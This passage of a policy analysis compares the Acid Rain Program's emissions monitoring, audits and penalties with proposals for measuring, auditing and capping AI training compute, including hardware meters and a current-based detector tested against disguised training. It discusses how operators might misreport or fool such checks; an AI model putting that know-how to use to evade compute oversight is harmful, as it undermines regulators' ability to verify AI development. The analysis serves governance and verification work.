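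The comparison with a reference method is more demanding. Testers bring their own equipment to the stack and measure the same gas at the same time as the plant's monitor. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, report that the average result was 2.5 percent or better, against a limit of 10 percent. All three worked in the EPA branch that oversaw the monitoring. At very clean units, a tiny difference can be a large percentage, so a monitor can also pass by reading within 15 ppm of the reference method.

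The regulation treats monitors that read low more strictly than monitors that read high. If a statistical test shows that a monitor reads lower than the reference method, the owner has to scale up its later readings. For example, if the reference method averages 800 ppm and the monitor 776, the owner multiplies each reading by 800 ÷ 776, or about 1.03. If a monitor reads high, the owner can't scale its readings down, and pays for emissions that never happened until the monitor is repaired. At the coal unit above, a monitor that read 3 percent low would miss about 1,200 tons a year, worth $180,000 at $150 an allowance.

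EPA specified how accurate the equipment had to be and let owners choose the technology. This pushed manufacturers to improve flow monitors, which few plants had used before 1993. EPA's field tests showed that an accuracy of 15 percent was already possible and that 10 percent was probably within reach. EPA set the limit at 15 percent through 1999 and 10 percent from 2000. Many commenters on the draft rule thought the 10 percent limit was impossible to meet, but in 2000 the programme's flow monitors averaged 3.3 percent.

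### What owners report when a monitor fails

Monitors break down and need maintenance. If owners could report zero emissions for the missing hours, they would have a reason to let their monitors fail. When an owner has no valid readings from a backup monitor or a reference method, they must therefore fill the gap with an estimate. The estimate rises as the gap lengthens and as the monitor's availability, the share of the unit's operating hours with valid data, falls.

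The current rule, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, is lenient about short gaps if the monitor is usually available. The owner reports the average of the hour before and the hour after for gaps of up to 24 hours if availability is at least 95 percent, or up to 8 hours if it is between 90 and 95 percent. For longer gaps, owners in both groups have to report either that average or a high value from the monitor's last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher. Below 90 percent, owners have to report a high value even for a one-hour gap.

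Suppose the sulfur dioxide monitor on the coal unit fails for 48 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The true concentration stays at 800 ppm, so the unit emits 239 tons. The table shows what the owner must report instead, using invented concentrations and an allowance price of $150.

| Availability | Concentration to report | In the example | Allowances needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
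| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 950 ppm | 284 | $6,750 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 1,000 ppm | 299 | $9,000 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | 1,200 ppm | 359 | $18,000 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the fuel could produce | 1,600 ppm | 478 | $35,850 |

When a monitor is available less than 80 percent of the time, the owner needs allowances for twice what the unit emitted. If the monitor missed 1,000 hours at that level of availability, the owner would need nearly 5,000 extra allowances, worth about $750,000. A backup monitor or a better maintenance contract would almost certainly cost less.

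If the monitor fails at a plant with a scrubber, the owner also has to show from other instruments that the scrubber was working. Otherwise the owner has to report the highest concentration the fuel could produce, as if the scrubber weren't there. For a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, that is at least ten times the unit's normal emissions. EPA later lowered some of the other substitute values for plants that can show their scrubbers were running.

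The lenient treatment of short gaps leaves a small loophole. An owner with a good record could schedule monitor maintenance for the hours when the unit burns its dirtiest coal, then report the average of two cleaner hours. The 24-hour limit and the need to keep availability above 95 percent restrict the gain. Without some leniency, though, owners would use up extra allowances every time they made a routine repair.

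### Electronic reports, audits and public data

Owners send EPA their hourly data every quarter, in a standard electronic format. The volume is too large to check by hand. McAllister, in *Enforcing Cap-and-Trade*, cites an estimate that 20 units produce three to four million data values a year. EPA gives owners software that finds formatting mistakes and missing entries before they submit a report. EPA then runs its own checks and tells each owner whether the data are acceptable. Quarterly reports give owners time to correct mistakes before the end of the year, when EPA compares emissions with allowances.

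EPA also runs checks that it does not share with owners. One flags units whose heat input doesn't match their electrical output. Heat input is the energy in the fuel burned, and for coal units EPA's method calculates it from the flow of gas in the stack. If a flow monitor reads 10 percent low, the plant appears to generate its electricity from 10 percent less fuel, which should stand out against the plant's past data. An altered sulfur dioxide reading would be harder to catch this way, since a plant can produce the same electricity from coal with more or less sulfur.

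EPA can arrange a field audit when a plant's data look odd, and it also picks some plants at random. Auditors inspect the monitors, read the maintenance logs, interview staff and watch tests, and some bring equipment to test the monitors themselves. Schreifels writes in *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs* that EPA also does a trial run of the annual comparison of emissions with allowances and warns owners who would fall short.

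EPA publishes the emissions data, so brokers can estimate how many allowances companies will need, and researchers or neighbours can look for anything suspicious. A single agency runs the whole system and applies the same checks to every plant. Schakenbach and colleagues think this helps convince buyers that a ton reported in one state equals a ton reported in another.

They also credit EPA's willingness to help. The agency met with utilities before and after it wrote the rules, and it answers several petitions a month from plants in unusual situations. In their experience, most violations came from misunderstandings, and owners often reported problems that EPA would otherwise have missed. That flexibility has made the rules long. Part 75 runs to several hundred pages, and by 2006 EPA's question-and-answer manual had added about 380 more.

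### Small sources and the cost of monitoring

Continuous monitoring would be wasteful for a plant that emits very little. About 36 percent of the regulated units had to use it, but these units produced about 96 percent of the emissions. Most of the others burn oil or gas, whose sulfur content varies less than that of coal. Their owners can instead meter the fuel and test samples for sulfur. EPA staff told McAllister that this method covered 2 to 3 percent of emissions.

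The smallest emitters can use an even simpler method. Owners of oil and gas units that emit no more than 25 tons of sulfur dioxide and 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year may multiply their fuel use by a standard emission rate. EPA deliberately sets that rate high, so owners who use this method need allowances for somewhat more than they emit. The method covers less than 1 percent of the programme's emissions. A higher cutoff would have saved more on equipment, but overestimates would then have made up a noticeable part of the market.

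McAllister cites an average monitoring cost of about $124,000 per unit a year. That is about $3 a ton for the coal unit above, but it would be almost $5,000 a ton for a unit that emits 25 tons a year, more than 30 times the price of an allowance.

Monitoring was a modest but noticeable part of the programme's cost. At an average of $124,000 each, the 445 units in the programme in 1995 would have spent $55 million on it, equal to about 7 percent of the $726 million to $832 million that researchers estimate plants spent cutting emissions that year. The share was probably higher in Phase II. If 36 percent of roughly 3,400 units had continuous monitors, the monitors cost about $150 million a year, or 11 to 15 percent of the $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion projected for the full programme. These figures are rough because they apply one average to different years and kinds of plant.

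### Could owners cheat?

Under Part 75, plant owners run the monitors, write the reports and pay the testers who check the monitors against the reference method. McAllister argues that trading also gives owners a reason to cheat, since every ton they fail to report saves them the price of an allowance. This incentive grows with the allowance price. The 3 percent undercount that was worth $180,000 at $150 an allowance would have been worth over $1.4 million when the price passed $1,200 in the mid-2000s. McAllister says that to keep owners equally honest as the price rises, regulators would have to catch more violations, punish them more severely, or both.

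Schakenbach and colleagues accept that there appears to be a conflict of interest and describe two safeguards. Owners must announce accuracy tests in advance so that officials can watch, and a responsible manager must certify each report and can face a fine or prison for a false statement. The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the plant knows, usually 21 days ahead, exactly when its monitor needs to be accurate, and the EPA division that runs the programme has waived its right to be notified. State agencies and EPA's regional offices still receive the notices unless they waive them too. The daily calibrations and the quarterly comparison of flow with output make it harder to adjust a monitor only for the test.

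Regulators found few violations. From 1995 to June 2005, nine sources paid $589,805 in total for breaking the monitoring rules, generally because they had failed to install or run equipment, carry out tests or report the results. Schakenbach and colleagues put overall compliance above 99 percent and attribute it largely to the design of the monitoring. But that rate depends on data that the plants reported, so it can't be used to measure how much they left out. The small number of cases could also mean that regulators weren't looking hard for violations. In 2009 an EPA enforcement official told McAllister that violations in the Acid Rain Program were a low priority.

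The average penalty in those nine cases, about $65,000, was much less than a large plant could have gained by slightly undercounting its emissions. Fines that small would do little to answer McAllister's worry on their own, but the threat of prison and the cross-checks in the data probably did more to discourage fraud. Even so, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than readers might draw from the 99 percent figure, namely that monitors performed well in tests, owners reported data for nearly every hour, and no large fraud came to light.

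Stranlund and Chavez take a more favourable view of self-reporting in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*. They find that it can reduce the cost of monitoring, and that regulators in a competitive market need not watch some companies more closely than others. One explanation is that every company saves the same allowance price by hiding a ton of emissions, so none has a stronger motive to cheat than the rest. EPA still uses its data checks to choose some plants for audits, which makes sense if mistakes are more common than deliberate fraud.

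Similar rules ran into many problems in RECLAIM, a market for sulfur and nitrogen oxides in the Los Angeles area. It began in 1994 and borrowed much of its monitoring from the Acid Rain Program. Continuous monitors covered 98 percent of its sulfur oxide emissions and 84 percent of its nitrogen oxide emissions. In the first few years, however, breakdowns and delays were so common that about 20 percent of the emissions data were estimates filling in for missing readings. McAllister counted 949 enforcement actions for violations between 1994 and 2006, against 78 percent of all facilities that ever took part. The most common reason was a late or missing report.

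The Los Angeles regulator said its sources used too many kinds of equipment and methods for it to write one program to check them all, as EPA had done for power plants. Instead, it sent inspectors to audit every facility every year, and a single audit could take weeks. The inspectors found software bugs, failed analysers and wrong calculations, some of which electronic checks would presumably have missed. EPA never audited every plant in this way, which is a reason for some caution about the sulfur programme's clean record. The Los Angeles experience also suggests that a regulator of training compute could copy EPA's light enforcement only if developers kept records similar to one another's.

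The Los Angeles audits also slowed the market. Inspectors finished some of them about nine months after facilities had settled their accounts for the year. Until then, owners couldn't be sure they had surrendered enough allowances, so they had a reason to keep spare ones rather than sell them.

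## Can training compute be measured that well?

Christoph's comparison between metering compute and measuring emissions at the smokestack is fair for chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which cloud providers record for billing. But most proposed limits require more than a count of chip-hours. To enforce a limit on training compute, a regulator has to know how many operations the chips performed. To enforce a limit on research, it also has to know what the chips were used for. The EPA never had to know how electricity was used, because a ton of sulfur dioxide used up one allowance regardless.

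### Two counts of one training run

One way to count starts from the model. A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. The formula, which researchers at OpenAI popularised in 2020, leaves out some smaller calculations.

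The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. It is usually well under 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, to try both formulas. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

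Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. In the 16-bit number format that Meta mainly used, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, so at peak speed the chips would have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta put utilisation at 38 to 43 percent, depending on the setup, so the second formula gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 to 25 percent more than the first.

Lost time probably explains part of the gap. During one 54-day stretch, the run stopped 466 times and the chips were training for a little over 90 percent of the time. The chip-hours may also include work outside the main run.

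| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, 40% utilisation, 10% of the time lost | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, 40% utilisation, but with the chip's 8-bit peak speed | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

The last row shows a simple mistake that causes a larger error than all the others. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit training run doubles the compute estimate.

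The first formula is similarly easy to misapply, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Multiplying by the larger number would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

An auditor with a developer's records could run both calculations and ask about any large gap, much as EPA compares a plant's heat input with its electrical output. But both calculations depend on the developer for some inputs. A cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours but wouldn't normally know the utilisation or the number of parameters or tokens.

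A regulator could avoid arguments about utilisation by issuing quotas in chip-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then have used 30.84 million chip-hours of quota, however much computation the chips did in that time. But a developer who raised utilisation from 35 to 45 percent could do 29 percent more training with the same quota, so the cap would loosen as utilisation improved.

### What counts as training

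Both formulas describe a single large run, but a developer does a lot of other computing before and after it. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a rule for deciding how much of this counts toward a model's total. The rule traces back from something the model produces and counts every computation that could have changed it, stopping wherever a person made a significant change to the input. Preparing the data counts, and so does fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If a larger model wrote some of the training data, the larger model's training counts too. Trial models that people looked at and discarded don't count.

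*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by contrast, would count work that turned out to be unnecessary. A cap on a company's research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, also has to cover experiments that never lead to a product. The table applies three rules to an invented developer, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Work | Main run only | Aguirre's rule | All research and training this year |
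|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | – | – | 3 |
| Training run that staff abandoned | – | – | 2 |
| Main training run | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Synthetic data written by an older model | – | 1 | 1 |
| Training the older model last year | – | 4 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 13 | 14 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (10 units) would cover this model under Aguirre's rule, but not if only the main run counted. The choice of rule matters far more here than the 10 to 25 percent gap between the two formulas.

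Aguirre's rule suits a threshold better than a tradeable quota. If the developer used the older model to write data for three new models, the older model's 4 units would count three times, although the chips did the work once. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. A start-up that downloads a model and adapts it with 10²² FLOP ends up with a powerful model, so a law meant to find powerful models should count the original training. Under a quota, somebody has already used permits for that training, so the start-up should need permits only for the compute it added.

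The exemption for discarded trials is also getting harder to apply. Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development tasks by August 2026. If Claude reads the results of a thousand small experiments and picks the settings for the next large run, no person has come between the experiments and that run, so the experiments would seem to count under Aguirre's rule.

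The usual formula for training compute is inaccurate for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever earned a good score. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer trains on all of them, the total is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it trains on only the best fifth, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵. The usual formula counts 6 operations per parameter for every token, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, too low in the first case and too high in the second.

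Finally, the regulator has to add up compute from different kinds of chips. Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100 and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about two and a half. These ratios come from specifications, and a chip with better specifications can still do worse on a particular job.

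The number format also affects any limit on computing speed. Aguirre wants stricter checks on clusters that can do 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about 500 H100s if the operations are 8-bit and about 1,000 if they are 16-bit.

### From chip logs to a public report

Lifland wants companies to publish verified compute allocation disclosures as a first step towards slowing AI. These are audited reports covering everything a company's chips do. They give usage in chip-hours, so nobody needs to work out how many operations went into each model. Larsen and Dean describe how a company would produce such a disclosure.

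The company first logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the chip-hours used. For a research job, the log also names the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It lists any other jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent that launched the job, if there was one. For customer traffic, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the exchange is later used for training. The company keeps the text as well, unless it has promised the customer not to.

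Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work with any positive effect on capabilities goes into the capabilities category, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to write. They think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use compute outside the category to advance capabilities very much.

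The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. A regulator could borrow the idea behind EPA's missing-data rule and count any chip-hour without a valid log entry as research. The company would then have a reason to keep its logs complete.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of how it calculated and checked them and an estimate of the error. It lists the conversion ratios between chips and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects from outside the capabilities category, for example 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

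The sample could be quite powerful. If a fraction *f* of the compute in that category really belongs under capabilities, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on it is

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

The chance that a sample includes some miscategorised compute is 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is in the wrong category and 45 percent if a fiftieth is. With a fresh sample every two weeks, even the smaller amount would almost certainly turn up within a few months. But readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description of it.

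Larsen and Dean suggest putting the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a document that carries real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully before signing. These checks would help less if staff misreported their work without telling anyone above them.

The last step is an outside audit, which Lifland divides into two tasks. Auditors have to check that the compute they can see matches the published shares, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, a rule against using the newest models inside a company would achieve little if the company could run them on chips that no auditor monitored.

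### How accurate an audit could be

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to look for loopholes. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This is a forecast about a system nobody has built, and it assumes that companies accept the extra measures and that these work as intended. Larsen and Dean write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal, which they published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

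How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. For example, a company with 1 million identical chips and a 15 percent cap on capabilities research could use 150,000 chips for that research. If the error is 6 percent of all its compute, the company could report 150,000 while using 210,000, which is 40 percent over the limit. If the error is 6 percent of the research figure, it could be using 159,000. A permit market could tolerate the smaller error, but the larger one would let a company hide more research than many start-ups do in total.

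The 6 percent figure is lower than the 10 percent that EPA allowed smokestack monitors, but it is harder to verify. EPA's testers could measure the same gas with their own instruments, and an auditor can similarly check a count of chip-hours against the records of the cloud provider that rented out the chips. But no independent measurement can show whether a job was capabilities research. The nearest substitute would be to have two auditors classify the same jobs independently and publish how often they disagreed.

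Some of those disagreements would be reasonable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. Larsen and Dean's definition counts this as capabilities work, which settles the question but means that some safety research uses up scarce quota.

In other cases, whether work counts as safety research depends on how the company uses it later. A team might use AI to write hundreds of difficult tasks to test whether a model is dangerous. If another team trains on those tasks six months later, the work has helped to build a more capable model, even though the company accurately logged it as safety research at the time.

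A regulator could therefore reasonably demand chip-hour totals accurate to within a few percent, but it would do better to set the cap low enough to leave room for error in the research share.

### What developers publish now

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate on a slowdown. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

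EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20. (Larsen and Dean's 6 percent is an unrelated error rate.) One week may not be typical, and outsiders can't tell from a share of research compute how much research the company does, because the share would still be 6 percent if Anthropic doubled all its research.

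For an outsider to check the number, Park writes, Anthropic would have to publish its definition of each category along with the figures and let someone rerun its classifier on a random sample of the jobs. Rerunning the classifier would show whether the company had applied its categories as described, but not whether they were the right categories.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor key figures such as these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In an early example of close outside access, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at the company (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.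 It said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. But readers have to trust METR, whereas anyone could look at EPA's emissions data. A compute audit would probably face the same conflict between confidentiality and public verification, since the logs that show what a research team is doing are also the ones a competitor would most like to read.

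Developers could publish each model's training compute more easily. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that they already know these numbers, partly because regulators require them, and could release them within a day. None of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its developer. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models from outside, but its estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and it can't make one for about half the models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates for its models had typically been too high.

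Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity more accurately. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres used, and Epoch AI estimated from this that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. An error of a quarter is much smaller than a factor of 30, but it is still far too large for settling permit accounts.

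A regulator that knew the price of compute could also check a developer's reported chip-hours against its spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company's filing to sell shares doesn't reveal how much it pays each of its main cloud providers. By early November, Anthropic also hadn't filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. A regulator with legal powers could ask for the payment figures and the contracts in confidence.

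*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act and the American reporting rules of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, both relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Neither set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Britain's system of voluntary evaluations also lacks one.

### Meters, sensors and inspectors

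Engineers could in principle build something closer to a smokestack monitor. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. Cloud billing records are usable today, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover developers who run their own chips. Electricity meters can already show that a large cluster is busy, but without other evidence they can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often the meters would raise a false alarm.

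Software can do better with more signals, such as network traffic and memory use. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. At that rate, it would still misclassify about 5,000 jobs in a data centre that ran 100,000. Nobody had systematically tested the method on operators who were trying to fool it.

A November 2026 experiment addressed that problem from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current from the two permitted activities, idling and running a model, and used it to flag any current that looked different. This method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised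 in five ways.

The method needs a complete recording of the permitted work, but not the operator's cooperation or any examples of forbidden work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor raised the alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which is a safe way to fail because everyone would notice.

Even if the method works across a whole data centre, it separates training from running a model, and a cap on research needs a different boundary. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is running a model to produce attempts, and AI agents that carry out research also do so by running a model. A sensor could therefore correctly report no training and still miss a great deal of capabilities research.

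Meters inside the chip could count operations directly. H100s already contain such counters, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them for finding bugs and software can access them. One alternative would put up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip to check that its owner still had permission to compute. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another would seal the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out.

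Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites estimates that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres.

Experts disagree about whether hardware could ever let rival governments check on each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In the meantime, the board suggests starting with developers' own reports and records that are hard to falsify. It also lists human auditors and legal protection for whistleblowers. An employee who knows what a project was for might be able to settle questions about how to classify it that a meter can't.

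Training compute is also harder to measure when the rules cover small clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four specify compute thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One would license or monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. Inspectors could visit every frontier data centre but not search every building that might hold two servers. A quota on a few large American developers could ignore clusters that small and rely on company logs, suppliers' records and auditors with legal powers, all of which are available now.

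Rivals would have fewer ways to measure each other's training compute under a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. On this view, governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. With better tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers.

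## Would automatic penalties make AI developers comply?

A plant owner who ended the year with too few sulfur allowances owed the government $2,000 and an allowance from a later year for each excess ton. The U.S. Code makes the fine due "without demand", so EPA didn't have to sue or get a court to find a violation.

Owners had 60 days after the end of the year to buy any allowances they still needed. Those who remained short had to pay the penalty by 1 July and send EPA a plan for making up the missing allowances, according to the regulations that J. J. Keller (2025) reprints. Owners could delay surrendering the replacements only if they showed that an immediate deduction would threaten the electricity supply. If an owner sent no plan, or EPA rejected it, EPA deducted the missing allowances from the owner's allocation for the next year.

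The fine rises with consumer prices. EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets it at $5,053 a ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. Owners could also face other penalties for the same shortfall. Title IV counts each excess ton as a separate violation of the Clean Air Act, and in 1990 the act's general civil penalty was up to $25,000 a day per violation.

### The compliance record

Almost nobody had to pay the automatic penalties. EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* found that all 431 units with sulfur dioxide obligations held enough allowances, and its *1997 Compliance Report* reported full compliance again. A few units fell short of allowances after Phase II added thousands of smaller ones. The table draws on five EPA reports: the report for 2000, *Acid Rain Program 2001 Progress Report* (2002), *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005), *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report* (2006)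 and, for 2006, *Acid Rain and Related Programs*.

| Year | Units short of allowances | Tons short | Fine per ton | Total fines | Allowances available per ton emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6 of 2,262 | 54 | $2,682 | $144,828 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2 of 2,792 | 11 | $2,774 | $30,514 | 1.9 |
| 2004 | 4 of 3,391 | 465 | $2,963 | About $1.4 million | 1.7 |
| 2005 | None of 3,456 | 0 | $3,042 | 0 | 1.6 |
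| 2006 | None of 3,520 | 0 | $3,152 | 0 | 1.7 |

In 2003 one unit had too few allowances to cover its emissions, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2003 Progress Report*. In 2000, 2001 and 2004 combined, plants emitted 32 million tons and lacked allowances for 530 of them, or about one ton in 60,000.

The few violations look more like mistakes than attempts to save money. The 54 missing allowances in 2000 would have cost at most $8,370, and the plant owners paid 17 times that in fines. In 2004 the price of an allowance rose from about $215 to about $700, so the 465 missing allowances would have cost no more than about $325,000, less than a quarter of the fine. The owners also had to hand over replacement allowances.

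An automatic fine is as large for a clerical error as for a deliberate violation, and EPA came to see this as a problem. A company might have plenty of allowances but leave too few in one boiler's account. By its compliance report for 1998, EPA had changed its rules to let spare allowances from other units at the same plant cover part of the shortfall, so that small accounting errors would not lead to "extremely large" penalties. From 2006, EPA compared allowances with emissions for each facility as a whole, which made such errors even less likely.

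### Did the fine cause the compliance?

Schmalensee and Stavins link the near-perfect compliance record to the fine and the continuous monitoring. But allowances were also plentiful, and until 2004 they generally cost less than $200, which was less than a tenth of the fine. A much smaller fine would probably have worked just as well.

Many owners also had no need to buy allowances. Plants used only about 65 percent of the allowances issued for 1996 and banked the rest. In every year in the table, available allowances exceeded emissions by at least 60 percent. By 2020 there were about 66 million allowances for 778,120 tons of emissions, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2021). EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) records full compliance for 2022, but with such a large surplus, this is very little evidence of the penalty's effect.

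The best test of whether owners complied only because allowances were cheap came in 2005, when the price rose from about $700 to about $1,550, or about half the fine, as buyers anticipated tighter rules. Every unit still held enough allowances to cover its emissions, which counts against that explanation. But 2005 didn't test compliance under real scarcity, because owners and traders still had 6.2 million allowances after settling their accounts for the year.

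RECLAIM, the Los Angeles emissions market, ran short of permits in 2000, when California's electricity crisis led power plants there to run far more than usual. The price of a permit for a ton of nitrogen oxides rose from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and some plants emitted more than their permits covered. One owner, AES, agreed to pay $17 million. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market and let them pay a fee for excess emissions instead. A regulator that fixes a penalty in advance should expect pressure to relax it when permits run out, especially if the public depends on what the violators sell.

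Spare allowances explain why so few owners had too few to cover their emissions, but they don't explain why owners would report those emissions honestly. An owner who hid a ton of emissions could sell the allowance that would have covered it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose an allowance costs *P* and the owner can hide a ton of emissions, with a chance *q* that EPA finds out. Hiding the ton saves *P*. If EPA finds out, the owner pays the fine *F* and surrenders a replacement allowance worth *R*. An owner who cares only about money will report honestly if

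*P* < *q* × (*F* + *R*)

If the price stays the same from one year to the next, *R* equals *P*, and honesty pays whenever the chance of detection is above

*P* ÷ (*F* + *P*)

At a price of $150 and a fine of $2,000, that is 150 ÷ 2,150, or about 7 percent. The table shows the same calculation with prices and fines from particular years.

| Date | Allowance price | Fine | Chance of detection needed |
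|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | $155 | $2,682 | 5% |
| End of 2004 | $700 | $2,963 | 19% |
| End of 2005 | $1,550 | $3,042 | 34% |

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rose more than sixfold in about five years, because the fine was indexed to consumer prices while the market set the allowance price. Plants had continuous monitors and EPA cross-checked their data, so the chance of catching a large fraud may well have been above a third. The chance of catching a monitor that read 2 percent low was probably lower.

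These percentages overstate how much detection EPA needed because they leave out other punishments. If a court had added the full $25,000 fine for each hidden ton, a detection chance of about 0.6 percent would have been enough at an allowance price of $150. A manager who knowingly certified a false report also risked prison.

The condition is much easier to meet for an owner who reports honestly but holds too few allowances. EPA is certain to notice the shortfall, so *q* is 1, and any fine at all makes buying the missing allowances cheaper than falling short. The size of the fine matters mainly for violations a company can hide.

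A regulator could set the fine as a multiple of the permit price, so that it rises and falls with the market. If the fine is *m* times the price, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 1 ÷ (*m* + 1), whatever the price is. California's carbon market gets a similar result without a fine. A company that misses the deadline must surrender four allowances for each one it lacked, which deters cheating if the chance of detection is above a quarter.

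### Fines for AI developers

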